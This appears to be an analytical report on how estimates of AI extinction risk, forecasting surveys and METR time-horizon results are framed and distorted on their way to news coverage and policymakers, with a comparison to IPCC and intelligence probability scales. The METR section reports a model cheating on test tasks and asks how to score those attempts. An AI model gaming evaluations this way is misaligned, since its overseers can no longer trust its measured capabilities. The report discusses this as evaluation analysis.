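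Forecasts of timing are even more sensitive to how the question is framed. In 2023, respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but a 50% chance that they would do so in every occupation only by 2116. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the 69-year gap is hard to justify.

Some critics object to more than the wording. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports computer scientist Thomas Dietterich's objection that framing questions in this way promotes the idea of AI as an existential threat. AI Impacts replies that it tests several framings for this reason, and that half the respondents answered questions about everyday harms such as misinformation before they saw any mention of extinction. This addresses the charge that the result depends on a single phrase, but it does not fully answer Dietterich.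 Every version of the question mentions extinction, so agreement among the versions does not show what researchers would have worried about unprompted. Portfolio cites another study that asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about their main concern, and only 3% named existential risk. A person can consistently give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about something else, but "3% of AI researchers" and "half of AI researchers" make very different headlines.

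Respondents who answer "5%" may also not mean five in a hundred. Ezra Karger and colleagues (2023) showed one group of respondents examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". The extinction probabilities came out almost a million times lower. AI Impacts doubts that its own respondents made this kind of mistake. It argues that someone who meant 0.0001% and wanted a whole number would presumably have entered 0% or 1%, and that respondents who had thought hard about the subject gave similar or slightly higher answers. It also knows of no other study with the same result. These arguments are reasonable, but the easiest way to settle the matter would be to give a random half of the next survey's respondents the "1 in X" format.

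### Who answers

The 2023 results describe the field only if the 85% who did not reply think roughly like the 15% who did. Critics suspect that worried researchers were keener to take part. AI Impacts has several good answers. It described the topic in its invitation as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, it paid respondents $50, and 95% of those who started the survey finished it. The strongest answer is that respondents who had given little or no thought to the social impact of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%.

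This makes it unlikely that enthusiasts produced the headline figure. It is weaker evidence about researchers who decline to take part because they find the exercise misguided, since they would be missing from the low-interest group too. AI Impacts knows of a few such people and thinks they are probably rare, though its evidence is an informal poll that only 12 non-respondents answered, two of whom gave objections of this kind among their reasons.

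The widely cited 5% median could fall if non-respondents differed even modestly from respondents. On the "extremely bad" question, 57.8% of respondents gave at least 5%. If fewer than about 49% of non-respondents would have done the same, a difference of about nine percentage points, the median for everyone invited would drop below 5%. Nobody has shown that such a difference exists, and the median might fall no further than 3% or 4%, which would hardly change the case for government action.

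Of the respondents who had worked in their current field for at least 20 years, 48% gave at least 5%, so their median was below 5%. AI Impacts reasonably concludes that seniority makes little difference to the answers, but even this small difference means that the headline claim that at least half gave 5% or more does not hold for this group.

Answers differ more when the question is put to a different population. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) used an adapted version of the question to survey the audience at a Harvard University event. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40–60% band and the mean was 50.5%. The audience had chosen to attend an event on AI risk, so it was not a random sample. The survey also asked people to choose a band instead of writing in a number, and it added wording about AI development continuing "unimpeded".

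Some survey respondents decline to give a number. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of human control, before 2050. Omni's summary, *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, reports that three mathematics professors said 60–80%, others thought the risk low, and some said far too little is known to make an estimate. A median leaves out the people who decline to estimate, though a policymaker might well want to know how many there are.

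### A median with nobody near it

The widest documented gap, cited by Lohn, is 250-fold. It is between two groups that the Forecasting Research Institute brought together and asked to work out why they disagreed. The sceptics' median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 0.1%, and the concerned group's was 25%.

Suppose five sceptics answer 0.05%, 0.1%, 0.1%, 0.1% and 0.5%, and five concerned people answer 10%, 20%, 25%, 25% and 40%. The pooled median is 5.25%, halfway between the highest sceptic and the lowest of the concerned. It looks like a moderate consensus, but none of the ten gave an answer close to it. Adding one more typical sceptic would lower the median to 0.5%, and adding one more typical member of the concerned group would raise it to 10%. The person who chooses the participants therefore has more influence on the result than any of the experts.

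A pooled median also doesn't show how persistent the disagreement is. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, neither group moved much towards the other during the study. The participants looked for near-term developments that might narrow the gap of roughly 20 percentage points, and one of the best they found was expected to narrow it by about 1 point. Governments that wait for the experts to agree before acting could therefore face a long delay.

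The two groups were much closer on the broader question of whether AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low self-reported well-being within the next thousand years. The sceptics put the chance at 30% and the concerned group put it at 40%. Much of their disagreement is therefore about how soon AI could cause harm and how severe that harm could be.

### Forecasts that depend on the speed of progress

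The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public in repeated waves. In the wave of 19 May to 10 June 2026, it asked about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. Respondents gave separate answers for a slow-progress scenario, in which AI in 2030 is merely a capable assistant, and a rapid-progress scenario, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the median expert's answers.

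| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Rapid divided by slow | 12.5 | 5 | 5 |

The Institute summarizes the effect of rapid progress as "a roughly 5x increase" in the probability. That is right for 2050 and 2100, but the increase by 2030 is 12.5-fold. In absolute terms, though, rapid progress adds less by 2030 (under 1 percentage point) than by 2100 (8 points). Someone campaigning for a slowdown could cite the fivefold increase, while an opponent could cite the rise of less than one point by 2030.

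Both rows are conditional forecasts, so an overall forecast would have to weight each one by the probability of its scenario. *Introducing LEAP*, an earlier summary of the panel's work, reports that the average expert gave rapid progress by 2030 a 23% chance and slow progress a 28% chance, which leaves 49% for progress in between. If the risk by 2100 in that middle scenario is between 2% and 10%, the overall figure is between about 4% and 8%.

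This is only a rough guide, because combining medians this way may not give the median of the experts' own overall forecasts, and the weights come from an earlier wave. A reader who commented on *Introducing LEAP* also objected that the weights were not probabilities. Forecasters had estimated the percentage of the panel that would eventually choose each scenario as the best match. An answer of 23% for rapid progress could mean that it is unlikely, or that the panel will probably split over whether it has happened.

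The condition also describes AI progress only up to 2030, so the 2% risk by 2100 under slow progress includes the possibility that progress speeds up later. Readers could easily mistake the 2% for the risk if progress stays slow until 2100.

The text of the Institute's summary gives only medians for these questions. For cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031, however, it gives a median of $70 billion under rapid progress and adds that experts see a one-in-four chance of $93 billion or more. Leaving out the spread matters because a median of 10% shows neither how much experts disagree nor how uncertain each expert is. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that these two sources each accounted for about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts across all questions.

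### How bad a catastrophe has to be

In the same wave, the median expert gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion of damage. The same panel's estimates for an AI disaster by 2050 are therefore 1%, 5% or 62%, depending on how fast AI progresses and how large the disaster is.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports figures that look far more alarming than the panel's median for 2030, which was at most 1%. The paper is a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and see the group's responses between rounds. Its 272 participants judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes between 2025 and 2030.

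Most of this apparent contradiction comes from differing definitions. The Delphi study counts an outcome as catastrophic if, for example, it causes more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. The panel's threshold is the death of a tenth of humanity, which is over 800 million people. A cyberattack that caused more than $100 billion in losses but no deaths would therefore qualify for the Delphi study but would not meet the panel's threshold.

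The answer format may also have pushed the figures up. According to MIT FutureTech's *Severity Likelihood Heatmap*, which displays the Delphi results, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, and the chart shows the average. An expert with no idea would naturally put 20 points on each level, twice the 10% cutoff. Experts also had to assume that governments and organisations would carry on with their existing practices, so these forecasts too are conditional. The figures for the 18 risks cannot simply be added up, because one disaster could count under several of them.

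### The same number from 241 language models

An official in a hurry may now ask a chatbot the question. Kauk asked 241 language models from 33 developers, using the general wording from the 2023 survey. The models' median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. The standard deviation, a common measure of spread, was 4.6 percentage points for the models' answers and 23 for the human researchers' answers.

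Part of the difference comes from the method, since Kauk averaged five answers from each model, which reduces variation. His figures on the models' consistency between runs suggest a standard deviation of about 6 points for single answers, still only a quarter of the human figure. The simulated experts in the cyber study were also more alike than the real ones.

Kauk does not treat the 241 answers as independent judgements. The models referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources in 18% of their explanations, and their training data probably included the published results. The answers also became more uniform over time, with a standard deviation of 5.5 points among models released before 5 March 2026 and 3.4 among later ones. Newer models did give higher upper limits when Kauk asked for a 90% interval, so a user who requests a range will get some sense of the uncertainty. A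 user who asks three different chatbots for a single figure will probably get about 10% each time, and could easily mistake answers based on the same surveys for independent confirmation.

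## How limits and conditions drop out between researchers and policymakers

Headlines about surveys often leave out part of the question asked. Limits and conditions can also be lost when people repeat a researcher's remark, a test result or an imagined scenario. We can see who dropped what by comparing the wording at each step from the original to a headline or a speech in parliament. The three statements traced here all drew unusual attention, so they can show what kinds of loss occur but not how common each kind is.

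### "More than 10% within the next decade"

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend), backed him the next day in a post quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" he wrote, adding, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade."

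Hubinger's second sentence, read with the one before it, gives an event (the death of all humans), a period (ten years) and whose estimate it is (his own). The number is a lower bound, so his central estimate is above 10% and could be 12% or 50%. He later added that present chatbots pose a low extinction risk, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. He was worried about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, arising from AI systems that improve themselves.

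News outlets soon reworded the estimate. The headline on the technology site Tom's Hardware, *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*, stayed close to the post, as did Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Scribner's *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), also in Axios, was looser, as were the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?* and Maxwell's *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (2026) on the San Francisco news site SFist.

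| Where | Chance | Period | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger's post | ">10%" | "within the next decade" | |
| Tom's Hardware, headline | "More than 10%" | "in the next 10 years" | None |
| Axios | Over 10% | Within the next decade | None |
| Los Angeles Times, headline | "10%" | None | Nobody named as the source |
| Los Angeles Times, summary | "more than a 10% chance" | "this decade" | One researcher becomes "researchers" |
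| Los Angeles Times, article | "greater than 10%" | "within the next decade" | None |
| Maxwell, headline | "10%" | "Within 10 Years" | None |
| Maxwell, summary | "10%" | "in the future" | Adds "without proper safeguards" |
| Scribner | "non-zero" | "in the next decade" | One researcher becomes "AI researchers" |
| Outlook India, opening | "more than 10%" | "within the next decade" | "all humans" becomes "humans" |

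Three versions of the estimate appear on the same Los Angeles Times page, and only the full article states it correctly. The phrase "this decade" probably comes from Coxon's warning, which the article also quotes. That wording shortens the period, because ten years from September 2026 ends in 2036, while the present decade ends in 2030 at the latest. If the yearly risk is constant, a 10% risk by September 2036 implies a risk of about 4% by the end of 2030. Moving the 10% to the earlier date raises the yearly risk from about 1% to about 2.4%.

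Maxwell's summary makes the estimate look smaller. It gives Hubinger's lower bound of 10% as his estimate, and it adds a condition, "without proper safeguards", that was not in his post. Hubinger's figure was for the overall risk, so it should already account for the safeguards he expects people to build. A reader who sees the added condition and expects good safeguards can conclude that the real risk is far below 10%.

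Scribner's "non-zero" leaves out even more, since it would also describe a one-in-a-billion chance. But he tells readers that there is no scientific way to determine the odds, a caveat missing from several reports that give the number more accurately.

Hubinger made it easy to confuse his own view with his employer's, because he began with "we" and switched to "I personally" only when he gave the number. Scribner's article has a summary line about "Anthropic's warning". Financial Express, an Indian newspaper, was more careful. It kept the bound and the ten years, reported that Hubinger thought the risk from current models was low, and said that the figure was not an official Anthropic forecast. A short bulletin from Manx Radio on the Isle of Man also reported his view that current models pose a low risk.

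Attributing a number to one person can still give it more authority than the evidence supports. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, argues that most non-technical people, including journalists, hear "10%" from someone with Hubinger's job title and assume it is an expert estimate. But no field has a track record of predicting an existential catastrophe. On this argument, describing Hubinger as "Anthropic's alignment science lead" is accurate but may mislead readers unless they also learn that the figure is a personal judgement.

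### What Geoffrey Hinton agreed to

On the day of Hubinger's post, BBC Newsnight presenter Victoria Derbyshire asked Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on machine learning, if he shared the view that AI had a more than 10% chance of wiping out humanity in the next ten years. According to the fuller account of his answer, in NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*, Hinton said that 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", that nobody really knows how to give a sensible one, and that assuming a risk as low as 1% would be "very foolish".

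Derbyshire then told him he had just called 10% a not unreasonable estimate of the chance that AI could kill all humans. "Yes," he replied. Her restatement left out the time period and his doubt that anyone could make the estimate. Newsnight quoted her restatement when it promoted the interview on X. NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026) reproduces the post.

NDTV made a different change. Its opening sentence says Hinton called a prediction of *more than* 10% "not an unreasonable estimate", but in the answer it quotes further down, he endorses 10%. This small change in wording extends the estimate to much higher figures, such as 60%, that Hinton did not endorse.

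A Chinese report, 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近* (2026), relayed Business Insider's account of the interview. It kept Hinton's remark that nobody knows how to make the estimate, and put it in bold, but it credited the "more than 10%" to Coxon instead of Hubinger. The two men appear to hold different views, since Coxon later told New York City's council that losing control of AI was more likely than not on the current path.

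Hinton's own figures have also covered different periods. In an October interview with the Guardian, as relayed by DoNews' *辛顿回怼黄仁勋*, he gave a 10% to 20% chance of extinction over the next few decades. If the risk were a steady 10% per decade, it would reach 27% after three decades. The two statements are consistent only if the risk falls mostly in the first decade, or if Hinton doesn't intend the numbers to be used in this kind of calculation. The second explanation is more likely. In the same interview, he said that he was not making a prediction and gave a number to convey that the danger is serious. Scribner reports that he had told CNN in August that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "just making a wild guess".

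### From the news to hearings and speeches

None of the members of Congress quoted in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) gave a percentage. They were responding to the simpler message that AI could end humanity within the next decade. One senior Democrat, speaking anonymously, said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong", and added that people who make extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. Nobody can tell whether Hubinger's number, stated with its limits, would have persuaded this lawmaker more.

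When he announced a bill to ban superintelligence, Senator Bernie Sanders told the public that AI's own builders admit it "could threaten the future of humanity", according to Common Dreams. His statement included no probability or time period, and it described a much broader event than the death of every human being. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) reported that Sanders also arranged a briefing for senators on 16 September, with Hinton among the speakers. Because the briefing was private, outsiders cannot check whether the senators heard Hinton's doubts along with his figure.

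British Prime Minister Andy Burnham acknowledged AI "risks" on the day of Hubinger's post, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. The government's written response to CBS News was also general, promising to keep testing advanced models and to base policy on evidence. A government can reasonably decline to repeat one employee's guess, but these replies do not show whether ministers understood it as a guess, a bound or a company forecast.

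At a New York City Council hearing on 5 October, Speaker Julie Menin asked company representatives to "quantify the risk posed by AI in the worst case catastrophic scenario", as KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026) reports. She did not specify an event or a time period. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI replied that she did not know, and that it did not matter whether the chance was "1% or 10% or 20%", because none of these would be acceptable. Menin called the answer "flippant at best".

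Stan (2026), *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all failed to quantify the worst-case risk at a hearing. Anthropic had no figure even though articles about "Anthropic's warning" had appeared less than a month earlier. The title quotes Coxon's testimony at the same hearing but omits the start of his sentence, "On the current path, I think", which made the claim conditional and marked it as his own opinion. He also applied "more likely than not" only to losing control, and said that this "could" end in extinction.

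Other coverage blurred the same two events. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quotes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano on a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control", which is alarming but isn't extinction. Common Dreams quotes another Anthropic employee, Samuel Marks, as writing that developers believe their technology could cause "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)". Solender's quotation leaves out the words in parentheses. News reports similarly shortened AI Impacts' phrase "extinction or similar" to "extinction".

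### A range that survived while its meaning changed

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave an estimate as a range, and British politicians kept the range. They changed what it was about.

| Source | Who holds the view | Event | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scribner | Amodei | "a catastrophic outcome" | 10–25% |
| A speech in the House of Lords, January 2026 | Anthropic's chief executive | "AI destroying humanity" | 10–25% |
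| A member of Parliament introducing a bill, September 2026 | The heads of AI companies | "ends all human life" | 10–25% |

The second version comes from the transcript on Parallel Parliament (2026). The third comes from UnHerd (2026), which reports what Alex Sobel claimed when he introduced a bill to stop the development of superintelligence. The campaign group ControlAI drafted the bill.

Catastrophe is a broader category than extinction, so extinction must be less likely unless every catastrophe Amodei has in mind would kill everyone. If half of them would leave survivors, his range for extinction would be 5% to 12.5%. Sobel's version also presents Amodei's view as a consensus among rivals. Listeners who know that honest estimates come with ranges might trust Sobel's version more than a bare "10%", although it differs more from its source than most of the newspapers' versions of Hubinger's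 estimate do.

Officials can also learn about the uncertainty without seeing any numbers. In a briefing, the House of Lords Library tells peers that experts disagree about "when, if ever" AI systems that actively undermine human control will become a significant risk. Peers could not calculate anything from that sentence, but they could see that the question is unsettled.

### METR's hours

METR, a non-profit research organisation, measures what AI systems can do and publishes confidence intervals with its results. Its best-known measure is the time horizon. METR records how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to an AI system. It then fits a curve that relates the time a task takes people to the system's chance of completing it. The 50% time horizon is the time at which that chance is 50%.

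A 16-hour horizon means that a system fails about half the time on tasks that take a person 16 hours. It doesn't mean that the system can work unattended for 16 hours, because the hours measure the person's time and the system may be much faster.

METR reported a horizon of "at least 16 hours" for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. The phrase "at least" reflects a limit of the test, because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. It does not make 16 hours a firm minimum, since the interval extends down to about half that. Shortening the result to "16 hours" presents the test's limit as the model's measured horizon and hides the possibility, well within the interval, that the true figure is two or three times as high.

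A confidence interval may leave out a choice that affects the result as much as the uncertainty it covers. METR gave three values for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the result depends on how it scores attempts in which the model cheated. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at eight-hour tasks, succeeding honestly in 40, failing in 30 and cheating in 30. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure and 70% if it counts as success.

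| Treatment of cheating | Success rate | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 40% | Below 8 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 57% | Above 8 hours |
| Count as success | 70% | Above 8 hours |

Running the test a thousand more times would narrow the interval around each value but would not settle which scoring rule to use. Someone who wants to know what the model can do for an honest user may prefer the first rule, but someone worried about what it will do to reach a goal needs to know about the cheating itself, which none of the three values shows. A report that quotes one value with its confidence interval but omits the scoring rule looks complete, even though readers need the rule to interpret the value.

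Reports for policymakers can also omit the success rate behind an estimate. The International AI Safety Report 2026, written for governments by a large group of experts, states that AI agents reliably complete some software tasks that take a person "about half an hour". The sentence gives no success rate or interval. The figure matches METR's late-2025 time horizons at an 80% success rate, rather than the better-known 50%.

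The choice of success rate greatly affects the estimate. In December 2025 METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model released the month before, had an 80% time horizon of 27 minutes. Its 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. An official could therefore read in one document that AI can handle half-hour tasks and in another that it can handle tasks of almost five hours, even if both documents describe the same model.

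The success rate that matters depends on the purpose. An employer who wants to delegate work without checking it may find even 80% too low, since "reliably" then allows one failure in five. A criminal who can keep trying until an attack works may find 50% enough, because four independent attempts at that rate give a 94% chance of at least one success. A government concerned about misuse could therefore underestimate what AI can do if it sees only the half-hour figure.

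### The year in the title of *AI 2027*

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027 and soon far surpass human abilities. Humanity dies out in one of its two endings. Within two months, JD Vance, the American vice-president, had told a New York Times columnist that he had read the scenario.

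Many readers took the year in the title of *AI 2027* as the authors' forecast. The authors described 2027 as roughly their most likely year, but their medians were later. At publication, Kokotajlo's median for artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most mental work) was 2028. Lifland's median for an AI system that outperforms the best human programmers was around 2030, and his 80% range ran past 2050.

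The most likely year can be much earlier than the median, just as the most likely loss in the ransomware example was far below the median loss. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance that some technology arrives before 2027, 18% that it arrives in 2027, 14% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, with the remaining 48% spread thinly over later years and the possibility that it never arrives. Her most likely year is 2027, but her median is 2029, and she thinks there is a 72% chance that the technology will not exist by the end of 2027. "She predicts 2027" would therefore be a poor summary of her view.

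Reading the title of "AI 2027" as a forecast made the danger look closer than its authors thought, and also distorted later news coverage. In November 2025, Kokotajlo said that progress seemed somewhat slower than in the scenario, and that he now usually said "around 2030", with a lot of uncertainty. In January 2026, the Guardian reported in a headline that a leading AI expert had delayed his timeline for AI's "possible destruction of humanity".

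His median had moved by about two years, from 2028 to around 2030, but anyone who started from 2027 would have counted a three-year shift. The headline also changed the event, because he had revised his date for the arrival of very capable AI, and destruction is only one of the things that happen afterwards in the scenario. The same confusion could later make the risk look smaller than the authors believe it is. If 2027 ends without such systems, critics may call the forecast a failure, even though the authors' medians were later than that.

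### Which losses raise the apparent risk

The examples fall into a few types. The last column compares the impression the shortened version gives with the original, regardless of the true risk.

| Kind of loss | Example | Apparent risk |
|---|---|---|
| A lower bound becomes a point | "Over 10%" becomes "10%" | Falls |
| A number becomes a vague word | "Over 10%" becomes "non-zero" | Usually falls |
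| The period gets shorter | "The next decade" becomes "this decade" | Rises |
| The period disappears | "Within the next decade" becomes "in the future" | Depends on the period the reader assumes |
| The event narrows to something worse | "Catastrophic outcome" becomes "ends all human life" | Rises |
| The event widens to something milder | "All humans" becomes "humans" | Falls |
| A condition vanishes | "On the current path" disappears | Rises if the condition made the harm more likely |
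| Someone adds a condition | "Without proper safeguards" appears | Falls |
| A personal view becomes an institution's | Hubinger's estimate becomes "Anthropic's warning" | Rises, through added authority |
| A success rate disappears | A result at 80% becomes "reliably" | Depends on the rate the reader assumes |
| A most likely year becomes a forecast | 2027 replaces later medians | Rises at first |

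In the two rows about events, the number stays the same while the event changes. A 10% to 25% chance that everyone dies is more frightening than the same chance of a catastrophe, so narrowing the event to extinction raises the apparent risk.

Leaving out limits and conditions can make a risk look either lower or higher. Maxwell's headline lowered Hubinger's figure by reporting a lower bound as a point estimate. The Los Angeles Times summary kept the bound but made the risk look higher by shortening the period and attributing the estimate to more researchers. International Business Times described Hinton's 10%, Hubinger's "greater than 10%", Amodei's range and the near-certainty of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, as different numbers on "the same claim". But Amodei's range covers catastrophe in general, and Yudkowsky's claim is conditional on someone building superhuman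 AI with present methods, so an average of the four would have no definite meaning.

Lack of space explains only some of these omissions. A Tom's Hardware headline included the bound, the period, the event and whose estimate it was, and "more than" is only two words. The basis for an estimate is harder to fit in, and Hubinger's post did not give one.

Press reports can overstate or understate an estimate of AI risk, and an official cannot tell which from the shortened wording. An official who assumes that reports exaggerate would be reasonable to discount "this decade" or "all human life", but discounting "10%" or "non-zero" would shrink an estimate that a journalist had already made smaller.

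## How official assessments put uncertainty into words and scenarios

Governments also commission assessments, in which experts review the research on a subject and report what it supports. In some fields the experts must use calibrated language, which ties words such as "likely" to a published scale. Climate scientists and intelligence analysts have had such scales for years. The main international assessments of AI rely much more on words whose meaning the reader has to guess.

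### The two climate scales

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body, reviews climate research for governments. Its reports use one scale, called likelihood, for how probable something is, and another, called confidence, for how well supported a finding is.

*Uncertainty* (2022), a chapter in a critical assessment of the IPCC edited by Kari De Pryck and Mike Hulme, describes how IPCC authors express uncertainty. They judge the type, amount, quality and consistency of the evidence, and then how far experts agree about it. They combine the two judgements into a confidence grade of very low, low, medium, high or very high. Where statistics or a formal survey of experts allow a numerical judgement, they can also use a likelihood term.

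| IPCC term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not | Over 50% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Many of the bands overlap. "Likely" means at least 66%, so an event with a 97% chance is also "likely", though authors would normally choose a stronger term.

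The IPCC's 2013 report used both scales for climate sensitivity, which is the eventual warming if the amount of carbon dioxide in the air doubles. Dethier (2023), in *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports*, quotes the estimate as "likely in the range 1.5°C to 4.5°C with high confidence". "Likely" means at least a 66% chance that the true value lies in that range, and "high confidence" means that the basis for this judgement was considered good. The report also called a value below 1°C extremely unlikely, with high confidence, and a value above 6°C very unlikely, with medium confidence. A government planning for the worst could see that the upper limit was less well supported than the lower one.

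The likelihood terms don't always come from the same kind of statistics. For human-caused warming in 2010–2019, Dethier lists three studies with 90% ranges of 0.89–1.17°C, 0.92–1.30°C and 0.94–1.22°C. The first is a credible interval and the second a confidence interval. The IPCC reported a range of 0.8–1.3°C, which contains all three, and called it only "likely". Dethier concludes that an IPCC likelihood is best read as a score for how well the evidence fits a claim, which makes results comparable but their practical meaning harder to judge. The cautious label does leave room for errors that all three studies might share, which the simulated ranges for AI-enabled cybercrime did not.

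### Why readers confuse likelihood with confidence

The IPCC's guidance to authors says that confidence should not be interpreted probabilistically. But "high confidence" sounds like a high probability, and earlier guidance encouraged that reading by defining high confidence as about an 8 in 10 chance of being correct. Statisticians also use "likelihood" and "confidence" in other senses. When IPCC authors give a likelihood without a confidence grade, readers are supposed to assume that confidence is high or very high, which few would guess.

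A fair coin and a coin of unknown bias are both about as likely as not to land heads on the next toss, but confidence in that estimate is very high for the fair coin and very low for the other.

### Bargaining over the wording

Government delegates must approve the IPCC's Summary for Policymakers sentence by sentence. Scientists can veto changes that misstate the science (Bommasani, 2025, *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*), but delegates can still delay a sentence or ask for a weaker one.

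*Uncertainty* describes the negotiations of July and August 2021. Saudi Arabia objected to the word "unequivocally" in the sentence on human influence. India argued that confidence and likelihood differed for the atmosphere, the ocean and the land. The scientists insisted that the sentence was a statement of fact, and the delegates agreed to name those three instead of the whole "climate system". Germany, by contrast, asked why the summary called it "virtually certain", rather than a fact, that land will keep warming more than the ocean surface. The scientists replied that natural variability could hide the difference for a while.

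In another objection, the Saudi delegation seems to have confused two percentages. According to the meeting's published record, it argued that "more than 50%" corresponded to "likely" rather than "very likely". But the 50% was the share of a temperature change due to one cause, and "very likely" described the probability that the share was at least that large. Someone can be 90% sure that a cause accounts for more than half of an effect.

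Before the delegates meet, authors sometimes keep a contentious finding out of the summary because they expect a fight over it, and leave it in the full report, which gets less scrutiny. Assessments can also omit extreme outcomes for scientific reasons. The IPCC's fourth assessment (2007) left rapid changes in polar ice flow out of its estimates, with only a note that it had done so. In later guidance, the IPCC told authors to report the tails of a distribution, since a levee built for the middle of the range of sea-level rise may be far too low if the rise reaches the top of that range.

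### The scales intelligence analysts use

American intelligence agencies follow Intelligence Community Directive 203, and British analysts use a scale called the probability yardstick.

| American term | Band | British term | Approximate band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Remote chance | Up to 5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
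| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95% or more |

An official who reads all three kinds of document has to keep track of which scale each one uses. A 40% chance is "unlikely" to an American analyst, a "realistic possibility" to a British one, and "about as likely as not" to a climate scientist.

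The American directive also forbids analysts to combine a confidence level and a likelihood in one sentence, something the IPCC did for climate sensitivity. Separate sentences take more space, but they make it harder to mistake one scale for the other.

None of the three scales works well for small risks of enormous harm. A 4% chance that AI kills everyone would be "almost no chance" on the American scale. Both 4% and 0.08% would be a "remote chance" on the British scale, although the first is 50 times the second.

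### Numbers in the International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report is the closest thing AI has to an IPCC report. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the second edition with guidance from more than 100 experts, including advisers nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. The writing team had full discretion over the text, which governments did not negotiate line by line.

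In the foreword, Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the project, says the team added scenarios and forecasts to help policymakers understand "the range of potential outcomes despite the uncertainty involved". The summary and the sections on future capabilities and loss of control do not assign numbers to words such as "likely" and "plausible". Bengio and colleagues express uncertainty differently depending on what they are estimating.

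| Quantity or event | How the report expresses it |
|---|---|
| Yearly gain in the efficiency of training methods | 2 to 6 times |
| Power needed for the largest training runs in 2030 | 4–16 gigawatts |
| Share of American electricity used for AI by the end of 2030 | 7.4% (median) |
| AI progress speeds up about threefold | 20% or 8%, depending on who is asked |
| Pace of progress to 2030 | Four "plausible" scenarios |
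| Loss of control over AI | Expert opinion "varies greatly" |

Official assessments give ranges for physical and technical inputs, single numbers for several forecasts, and only words for the gravest risk. This leaves policymakers with the least information about the most serious outcomes. The difference partly reflects the available evidence, since researchers can extrapolate electricity use from past data.

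Experts in AI forecasting gave a median answer of 20%, and superforecasters 8%, when asked whether six years' worth of AI progress, as measured from 2018 to 2024, could happen in two. Neither figure has a range.

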